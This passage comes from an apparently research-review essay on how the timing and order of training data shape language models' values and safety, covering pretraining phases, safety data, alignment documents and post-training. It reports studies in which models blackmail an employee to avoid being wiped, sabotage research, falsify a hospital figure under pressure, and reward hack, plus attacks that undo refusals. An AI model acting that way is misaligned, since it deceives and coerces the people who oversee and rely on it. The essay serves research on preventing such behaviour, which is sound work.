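λ is defined using the weight settings near the current one whose error is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If a model has one weight, w, and its error is w², the acceptable values lie within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, it rises more slowly near zero, and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the range of acceptable values 100-fold in the first case and only 10-fold in the second. A model with a lower λ is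 therefore simpler in the sense that its weights can be less precise. For a real network, the researchers estimate λ by nudging the weights at random and measuring how much the error rises.

The researchers placed a boundary between phases wherever λ briefly levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each phase.

| Phase | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
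| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and starts to use word position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads, the parts that look back at earlier text, start to focus on the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to continue patterns from earlier in the text |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No clear change found |

The induction circuit forms over phases 3 and 4. Suppose a story has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the model now reaches "Ms" again. The phase 3 heads have already marked "Okafor" as the token that came after "Ms". The phase 4 heads locate the token with that mark, and the model predicts "Okafor". The phase 4 heads depend on the phase 3 heads, which helps explain why they form later. The two sets had begun to connect in phase 2, before the model's predictions showed any sign of the ability.

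Hoogland and colleagues found similar phases with other random seeds but don't claim that every transformer has them. They also expect only large changes to show up in λ, so a model could come to favour honesty or flattery without visibly affecting λ. Detecting a change also doesn't explain it. A year later, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still listed the main changes in the fifth phase as undetermined.

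### How regular the unplanned order is

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found similar regularities in a larger study of over 1,400 checkpoints. A model's predictions mostly followed the frequency of single words early in training, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. This pattern held for three architectures, two datasets and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

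*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks and found that models learned them in much the same order. They learned copying early, then changes such as putting a word in capitals, then translation and harder tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 means identical) averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs. It was much lower when the researchers defined learning relative to each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

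They call this an implicit curriculum. It may be one reason sorting text from easy to hard has helped so little in pretraining, since models seem to learn easy things first anyway. The order isn't strict, though. In 22 of 76 cases, a model learned a combined task before at least one of its parts.

None of the 91 tasks tested moral concepts, and the studies of moral concepts during OLMo-2's training followed a single run. Nobody yet knows, therefore, whether moral concepts appear in the same order from run to run. Even if they do, the finished models could behave differently, just as van der Wal and colleagues' runs gave different answers despite similar accuracy.

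### What a curriculum would have to add

These results are evidence against the claim that models need a staged curriculum to form readable moral concepts. Such a curriculum could still make the concepts more robust or more distinct, for instance by separating loyalty from authority.

Reblitz-Richardson took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B and trained three versions of it further, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", one on fairy tales and fables, and one on Darwin. Probes detected moral content about equally well in all three (74% or 75%). But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, the probes failed soonest in the version trained on bare statements. That version still did worst after a correction for the size of the activations, though its gap from the fables version was then only just statistically significant. The fables version did no better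 than the Darwin version. This is one small experiment, but it gives some reason for caution about starting a curriculum with simple definitions.

The most useful improvement would be a closer link between a concept and the model's choices. Suppose a probe classifies a false hospital record as dishonest with 99% accuracy in both a staged and a shuffled model. If the shuffled model enters the false record in 20 of 32 runs and the staged model does so in 2, the staged model is more honest, but its concept of dishonesty is no easier to read. To show that the staged model's values are more readable, researchers would have to use its activations to predict its choices in new situations more accurately than they can for the shuffled model.

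Yu and colleagues show that moral directions can affect a model's answers. When they added a moral foundation's direction to the activations, agreement with that foundation on a moral questionnaire rose roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 pairs of model and foundation. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives. But they measured stated opinions, and changing an answer this way doesn't show that the model relies on the direction without the intervention.

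### Knowing a norm and following it

A text predictor needs a clear concept of dishonesty to continue a liar's lines in a novel, so having the concept is weak evidence of how the predictor itself will behave.

According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, models form a broad moral understanding in pretraining, while post-training builds a separate mechanism for refusing requests. This mechanism uses only a narrow part of that understanding, related to harm. A model might therefore recognize that a plan to betray a friend's confidence is wrong and still help with it.

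In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the gap directly with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital gets a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, the post-trained model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose to report 38. When told that it was Dana, it reported 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

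This model acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, and did so less often in versions without the pressure. Part of this gap between judgment and action may come from the format, because the model could reason before judging but had to choose an action with a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its actions moved closer to its judgment. The model also only selected actions from a menu. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents.

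Two of the models in Reblitz-Richardson's comparison started from the same pretrained weights, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's post-trained version had the gap, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 post-trained, showed none that the test could detect. Pretraining therefore didn't determine whether the model would follow its own moral judgment.

Both versions had the same ordinary pretraining, so their results don't show that pretraining can't matter. Aydin and colleagues would expect a raised model to depend less on what developers do afterwards. Researchers could test this by applying both post-training recipes to a staged base model and a shuffled one. If the two recipes produced rates of 20% and 2% in the shuffled model but 5% and 3% in the staged one, staging would have made the model's conduct more predictable, even if probes detected its moral concepts no more accurately.

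However, a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which obeying a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. In these scenarios, reasoning before acting still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule.

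## Safety data introduced early, late or midway in pretraining

Ordinary pretraining gives a model readable moral concepts but leaves much of its conduct to later training. Developers could instead put lessons about safe conduct into the pretraining text, and Aydin and colleagues want them to do so from the first token. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when such lessons should begin. They studied a narrow value, refusing harmful requests, and varied only when the lessons started, not whether easy lessons came before hard ones.

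### Teaching about harm during pretraining

The simplest way to make pretraining text safer is to delete the worst of it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing the most toxic 9% or so of one corpus reduced the model's toxic output by about 18% on the paper's combined measure. It also reduced the model's ability to recognize toxic text by about 1%.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the bad text in the training data and labelled it. They scored each sentence with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds, and the researchers then had it write after a "good" marker. In small models with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

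Korbak and colleagues also tried starting the labels late. On a second task, avoiding the release of personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 when the labels ran through all 3.3 billion tokens of training, 0.0018 when they covered only the second half, and 0.0023 when they covered roughly the last tenth. All three models finished training on labelled text, so recency doesn't explain the gap. But the models that started late also saw only about a half and a tenth as much labelled text, and the researchers link the result to the quantity of feedback.

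In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and taught them about harm in several ways. They first scored web pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the harm. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which someone asks for help with something harmful and gets a polite refusal with reasons. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they called moral education.

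To test whether the effects of the safety data lasted, Maini and colleagues gave each model ordinary post-training, including some safety training, and then trained it further on school mathematics problems. Harmless training of this kind often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
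|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

By these figures, moral education brought the smallest gain, 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewriting, although Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest. Its gain may be smaller because it was added last, when the earlier additions had left less to fix.

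In the last method, a program scattered a special tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" through harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the tag near such text. The researchers then used these predictions to steer the model with a procedure called SafeBeam, which develops several versions of an answer at once. At each step, it discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, then keeps the most probable of the rest. With tags and SafeBeam, the rate fell to about 8%. It was about 30% when the tags were introduced only in fine-tuning, though that model had also seen far fewer of them.

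Maini and colleagues compare their method to how children first see safe material, then learn about painful subjects in a classroom, and also learn to refuse bad company. But they used all these materials from the start of pretraining, so they did not test whether that order helps.

### Four starting points

Sam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested part of it. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model saw the lessons from the start. Two others trained on safe text alone for the first 20% and 60% of the run, respectively, before the lessons were added. A fourth trained on safe text alone throughout. The researchers ran these tests with and without tags, and gave all the models the same post-training.

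They tested the models after pretraining, after post-training, and after further training on school mathematics. They also used an automated attack that searches for wording to make a particular model comply. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the few most likely.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
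|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Automated attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier lessons generally make models more robust, and most of the SafeBeam column supports this. With ordinary sampling, though, models usually did best when a period of safe text came before the lessons, which modestly supports staging. The researchers suggest that absorbing general knowledge first may make the lessons last longer.

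The differences after post-training matter least, because every model then complied with only a few per cent of harmful requests. The models differed much more clearly after the mathematics training. That test is also the most relevant to predictability, since a developer needs to know whether a value will persist through unrelated training.

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. This result agrees with the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% in the earlier experiment, but it concerns the content of the training data, not its timing.

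A model can also become safer just by refusing more requests. With ordinary sampling, the models given safety data early were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more harmless requests, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

### Reading safety from the activations

Sam and colleagues also fitted linear probes to tell safe web text from unsafe text. The probes did better the earlier safety data was introduced, and they did best on models trained with tags from the beginning.

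The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random unsafe text a higher score than a random safe one. In the last layer of the models that had only been pretrained, AUC ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.82. So with the best starting point, the probe ranked at most about four more pairs in every hundred correctly than with the worst. Sam and colleagues call this a much cleaner separation, which seems too strong to me.

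The tags also make the result less surprising, because predicting a tag that appears only in unsafe text trains the model directly on the distinction the probe looks for. A model with tags from the start got up to two and a half times as much of this training as one that started 60% of the way through pretraining. Without tags, starting early helped only slightly. The probes classified web pages, so the result doesn't show whether these activations could predict when a model will refuse.

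### Earlier lessons or more lessons

As in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, all three models that had lessons kept them until the end of pretraining. Recency was therefore about the same for all three, which is a strength of the design, but the dose differed because models that started the lessons earlier received more of them.

| Start | Tokens left in the run | Tokens of lessons at 10% | Share needed for an equal dose |
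|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 60 billion | 4% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 48 billion | 5% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 24 billion | 10% |

The last column shows a way to fix this. Each model would train on 24 billion tokens of the lessons if they made up 4% of the text from the start, 5% from the 20% point or 10% from the 60% point. Sam and colleagues didn't run this version.

They acknowledge the problem and reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. If it had, the model that got safety data from the start of pretraining (0%) should have been the safest on every test, but with ordinary sampling it usually wasn't. I think this does rule out the simplest explanation, that more safety data always makes a model safer.

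Dose could still be the explanation, because a medium dose can be best. Maini and colleagues tried inserting their tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions in harmful text, and 5% gave the safest model. If the lessons as a whole behave the same way, starting them 20% of the way through pretraining could work best because 480 billion tokens of the mix is closer to the right amount than 600 billion, and the safe beginning might contribute nothing.

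The reply is also weakest for the results that best support an early start. In most of the SafeBeam tests and in the probe results with tags, the model with the largest dose did best, as one would expect if dose were responsible.

### Five samples from one model

Sam and colleagues pretrained one model for each condition. The error bars for ordinary sampling come from five sets of answers generated by that model with different seeds, not from five pretraining runs. SafeBeam gives the same answer every time, so its results have no error bars. The method description makes clear that the probe results come from five fits of a probe to the same model, though some captions mention five training runs.

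The error bars therefore show how much one model's answers vary, not how much a second model would differ if the researchers repeated the pretraining with another seed. In an experiment described earlier, researchers repeated only the fine-tuning, and copies that differed only in their seed still became more harmful by different amounts. A second pretraining run could easily reverse a result in which 20% narrowly beats 0%.

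The experiment did not repeat its pretraining runs because that would have taken too much compute. Each run took 32 high-end chips six or seven days, so running the four main conditions five times each would occupy the same chips for about 130 days. Skipping the repeats is understandable for a university group, but the experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether repeated runs agree, which is one kind of predictability.

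### Why removing harmful text can backfire

Maini and colleagues think that a model trained only on safe text is less safe because it has never seen anything like a harmful request and so never learns how to respond to one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed explanation, based on how a network stores rare concepts.

A network usually has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts have to share. Let vᵢ be the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

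Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ|

taken over all other concepts j. It is 0 if the concept has a direction of its own and 1 if it lies along the same line as another concept. They trained a tiny network to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, which makes it impossible for the average entanglement to fall below 0.43. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. As the researchers made it more common, its entanglement dropped towards the others' level, about 0.8.

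If toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, pushing a model's activations away from it will also disturb whatever else shares its direction. To test this on real text, the researchers trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and pretrained two models on each mixture.

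As expected, models trained on more 4chan text generated more toxic text. But probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean model, and more of its attention heads gave very accurate probes. When the researchers steered the models by shifting activations in 30 heads away from toxicity, some of the models trained on 4chan became less toxic than the clean model. With strong steering, toxicity first fell and then rose as the share of 4chan text increased. The researchers don't recommend a share as high as 25%.

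This suggests that a staged curriculum would teach honesty poorly if its first stage contained no lies and lasted too long, because the model could end up with an unclear concept of lying. A short first stage without lies may do no harm, since the models that had only safe text for the first 20% of training did well.

Removing text from the training data works better against dangerous knowledge than against bad conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities and shows promise for making open-weight models harder to tamper with. A model trained on no virology can't give much help with a dangerous virology experiment, even if it doesn't refuse. Lying requires no specialized knowledge that a developer could remove to make a model honest.

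### Retests and later starts

Nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the timing experiment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also stages safety lessons, but during preference training, after pretraining. On three models that already had safety training, its curriculum matched or slightly beat the standard method. The largest change was a drop in harmful answers on one test from 6.7% to 3.8%. Each comparison used a single run.

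Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, retested the model that Maini and colleagues released and found that it refused direct harmful requests almost every time. But after they trained it on harmful answers, it complied with more than 75% of such requests, as did an ordinary model with safety post-training. SafeBeam lowered this rate, but it stayed above 60%. Training on harmful answers is a much harsher test than training on mathematics, so the two sets of results don't conflict, but these results do limit the claim that safety learned in pretraining is hard to remove.

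The same researchers built an artificial world of drugs and their effects to find out why safe text isn't enough. A model might read that drug B leads to heart failure, which is useful to a patient. It can then tell a poisoner which drug causes heart failure, although no text in its training put it that way round. When the researchers deleted all statements that went from a harmful effect to the drug that causes it, one attack still worked 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. When they rewrote those statements with warnings instead, the rates were higher, at 43.0% and 62.0%. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

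*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a similar problem in image generators, which still produced unsafe images when their training set contained none, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Fine-tuning on safe images made the problem worse.

*Beyond Safe Data* addresses this by inserting a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and continuing to do so in post-training. In the artificial world, this cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without loss of accuracy. Models trained on real text recognized 91% of unsafe answers with verdicts in both stages, compared with 80% when the verdicts were added only in post-training. The models with verdicts in both stages also kept giving them for longer when the researchers trained them on harmful answers. This is further evidence that pretraining can make a tendency more stable, though once again the more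 stable model had received much more training of the relevant kind.

The protection also depended on the developer staying in control, because the researchers had mixed a few safety examples into the harmful training data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, the success rate after harmful training rose from 7% to 79.5%. The researchers suggest that a larger model might need the verdicts only in a later part of pretraining, but they haven't tested this.

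There is better evidence that safety data can work when introduced late. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained finished base models on about 200 million tokens of worked examples, in which the model reasons about what a request is for and what could follow from answering it. The examples used the same format for harmful requests and for ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, and general ability improved.

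Most of that safety survived later training on general data alone. The models also stayed safer than ones trained with the *Safety Pretraining* approach or with documents about how AI systems behave. Two hundred million tokens is one three-thousandth of the 600 billion that Sam and colleagues used for a single run. So an early start doesn't seem necessary for a model's refusals to survive harmless training, provided the late safety data is good enough. But Zhao and colleagues changed the content and format of the data along with the timing, so their results don't show whether the same examples would have worked even better at the beginning.

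## Documents about good AI conduct, taught before behaviour is trained

A model that refuses every harmful request can still do harm without being asked to when it works as an agent, for example by deceiving its developers to avoid being replaced. Two groups of researchers have tried to prevent this by first training a model on synthetic documents (training texts written by language models) about AI systems that behave well, and then training the model to behave well itself. This resembles a two-stage curriculum, with an account of good conduct followed by practice.

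### Reading about well-behaved AI systems

Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that lie or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose the same actions. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, added 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the material about AI.

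Their test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. For 2,671 questions, the researchers had language models write thousands of matching documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In each document, an AI system in a similar situation chooses the good action, with an explanation of why it rejected the other. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

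The table shows how often each model made the bad choice before post-training. Any documents the researchers added made up about 1% of the text.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

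The good documents also helped on questions that none of them covered. Removing discussion of AI helped less, which fits Maini and colleagues' view that a model has to read about harm to learn how to respond to it. A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text may show uncertainty more than a leaning towards bad conduct, but guessing can't explain the 9%.

All the models then had the same post-training, which included some safety examples. Bad choices fell to 34.9% in the model given ordinary text, but rose from 9.2% to 13.2% in the model given documents about good AI conduct. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch, because the safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the documents concerned deception and power.

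### The same documents at different times

Tice and colleagues also varied when the models trained on the documents about good AI conduct. One model trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, and another only in midtraining. A third finished midtraining without them, then trained on another billion tokens, half of which came from these documents.

| When the model read the documents | Tokens of documents | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
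|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| At the very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Before post-training, the models trained on the documents latest did best, as one would expect from recency. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did best, but it was only two points ahead of the model trained on about a tenth as many at the very end. When the researchers told both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9.3% and 9.4%.

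Five billion extra tokens of early lessons made only two points' difference, which weakens Aydin and colleagues' case for teaching values from the first token. If early lessons shaped a model in ways that later ones can't, the difference should have been larger.

The documents about badly behaved AI raise another problem for that case. A model trained on them throughout made the bad choice 26.9% of the time after post-training, less often than the model with no added documents. A model trained on a tenth as many at the very end did so 45.7% of the time. Early exposure therefore did no lasting harm on this test. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may make bad conduct easier to correct in post-training, much as Li, Chen and colleagues found that training on some 4chan text made toxicity easier to steer away from.

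The early documents did seem to have some lasting effect. The model that read documents throughout had the same amount in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus five billion tokens of them before that, and it ended up at 13.2%, compared with 24.2% for the midtraining-only model. But this comparison changes the dose as well as the timing, as the start-time experiment by Sam and colleagues did. Researchers could separate the two by spreading half a billion tokens of documents over the whole run or by putting them all at the beginning, but Tice and colleagues did neither.

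The two late models were trained on equal amounts of the documents, and the one trained on them last did better by nine points. The gap could be due to recency. It could also be due to concentration, because the documents made up half of that model's final training text but only about 1% of the other model's midtraining text.

### How far the effect reaches

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Their error bars come from eight ways of presenting the same questions, not from repeated training, so a two-point gap could easily reverse if the models were retrained.

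The questions are also simple, since the model picks one of two actions in a single step and never carries it out. It has also read thousands of texts about similar dilemmas. When the researchers instead used long fictional stories with a kind and steadfast AI character, the models improved much less. The researchers suggest that too much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, or that the other documents worked so well because they resembled the test.

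In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of documents about good AI conduct, one on 340 million tokens about bad conduct, and one on neither. They then gave all three copies reasoning training on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

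On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though they were closer together than in the original study. On most tests of conversation, the documents about bad conduct helped about as much as those about good conduct, and both copies did at least as well as the one without documents. On tests of the model as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make the topic of AI misconduct more prominent to the model. Tice and colleagues and Aydin and colleagues both expect such training to work because the model copies the conduct it reads about, but if OpenAI's explanation is right, that isn't what happened here.

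The evidence on stability is mixed as well. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, which barely changed how often the models made bad choices. But none of the pretraining mixtures consistently reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. After training on risky financial advice, the model trained on documents about good AI conduct throughout pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

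*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with a larger model and documents aimed directly at the problem. Researchers took a 70-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained and trained it on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The documents were meant to keep the model, if it did learn to cheat, from also concluding that it was a bad character in general, but they didn't.

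### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic, which develops Claude, faced the problem in a model it had already released. In one of its fictional tests, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe Claude. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this kind of behaviour.

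They first tried the obvious method, training on examples. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, in which an AI system could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the system didn't use those means. This only lowered the average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%.

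Next the researchers changed how they produced the answers. They gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote them, telling it to think carefully about ethics, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instruction before training. The AI system in the examples still turned down the unethical option every time, but now tended to explain its values as it did so. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

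| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Examples that include good reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples that include good reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. In the conversations, a person has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so they never show an AI system resisting a temptation of its own. In one, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude explains what it would want to know first and suggests ways to speed up the approval process.

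The model trained on advice conversations also generalized better, doing best on a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The tests also required the model to act as an agent, which the advice conversations never did.

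It's less clear that the reasons made the difference. The extra instruction changed the attitudes in the answers along with the explanations, for example by making the AI system more willing to defer to people. The advice also depended on a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, although the unrevised answers presumably gave reasons too. So giving reasons isn't enough, and their quality seems to matter a great deal.

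Training on behaviour can generalize too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including some outside the training areas. Anthropic's first set of examples may have done poorly because it was narrow and its answers were mediocre.

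### Anthropic's constitution as reading material

Kutasov and colleagues also used documents. They suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on how AI characters behave in its pretraining data, which includes science fiction where many of them behave badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often in a test when the AI system had a name other than Claude.

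To change those expectations, the researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. Some documents imitated blog posts or podcast transcripts, and others discussed the constitution the way a student might write about a country's. They also included stories about AI characters who act well, with narration explaining the characters' decisions. They then gave the models a short period of ordinary chat training. With a large, well-made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

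These stories helped, while those that Tice and colleagues used had little effect. The narrated reasons might explain the difference, but so might the stronger models or the accompanying documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of a story matter.

A second version of each set of documents presented the same information as chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. Models trained on the documents had better recall of the constitution than models trained on the chats, and their answers contained fewer fabricated details about it. The difference between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

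Anthropic then applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had first trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But this phase rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training had no such rewards, which may be one reason the effects of its documents faded. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage cheating.

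*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative worry. A capable model might notice that language models wrote these documents and that nothing else in its training text refers to them. It could then conclude that its developers had tried to deceive it, and come to mistrust them. No experiment has shown this. Openly fictional stories seem less likely to cause such mistrust than invented blog posts.

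### When the examples disagree with the documents

There is a good argument for putting the documents first. Suppose a later example shows Claude refusing to falsify a figure after a warning from the compliance department. A model could learn from it to be honest, or to avoid getting caught. If the model has already read that Claude cares about honesty, it may be more likely to learn to be honest.

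In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task to test this. A model assigns crews to trading voyages, and can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. One group of models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two principles led to the same choice.

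When the principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit. The two versions had therefore learned different motives from identical examples because of their earlier reading.

The effect was fragile. The researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the right answer was the cheapest crew instead of the charter's choice. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so someone who had only interviewed it would have predicted its choices badly.

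The documents also did less for rules that the examples never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues gave the models examples of five of the charter's seven clauses and tested them on the other two. The largest model followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced every document that showed a dispatcher applying the two clauses with general descriptions of them. The experiment used a simple invented world and ran most conditions only once, but the results suggest that descriptions of good conduct work best alongside demonstrations.

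Unrelated training can also erase the advantage of documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught a small model compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test after training on documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions. The comparison also favoured the documents because they supplied about 27 times as many tokens of relevant text.

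### No reversed condition

In *Teaching Claude Why*, models either trained on the documents before the examples or skipped the documents. No condition put the same documents after the examples or mixed the two together. The study therefore supports teaching reasons, but it doesn't show that developers should teach them first.

The results on examples and advice suggest that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct can still work late in training. Claude Sonnet 4 had already been post-trained when Kutasov and colleagues gave it the advice conversations that cut misconduct to about 1%.

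Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* contains a hint that documents should come before chat training. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good traits and then on chats that displayed them. They had trouble with models losing basic abilities, and starting from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to chat seemed to help. But this wasn't a controlled comparison, and the benefit they describe is that the model kept its chat skills, not that its values were more stable.

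Google DeepMind also found that models could describe the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. The chats improved behaviour on every safety test, and the documents on most. This fits the idea that documents teach a model what its character is supposed to be and chats teach it to act that way, but both could work in either order.

A direct test would train several copies of one base model on the same documents and examples. Some copies would get the documents first, some the examples first, and some a mixture. All would finish with the same short course of ordinary chat training, to reduce the effects of recency and restore any lost chat skills. If the blackmail rate were 19% with documents first and 45% with documents last, order would clearly matter. If it were close to 19% in every order, developers could add the documents whenever it was cheapest. Researchers could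 also include a few examples that reward bad conduct, as Baines and colleagues did, and check whether those examples affect the model's conduct less in one order than in another.

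## The order of post-training steps and the stability of opinions

Post-training steps are easy to rearrange, and researchers have swapped some of them to measure the effect on a model's opinions. Their experiments use three training methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works like pretraining on a much narrower set of texts. Developers collect questions and good answers to them, and the model learns to predict each answer by minimising −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to answer y given question x. If most of the answers favour gun control, the model will tend to favour it too, whether or not anyone meant to teach that.

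Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to each question, a chosen one (y₊) and a rejected one (y₋). It keeps a frozen copy of the model from the start of the step, π_ref, and minimises

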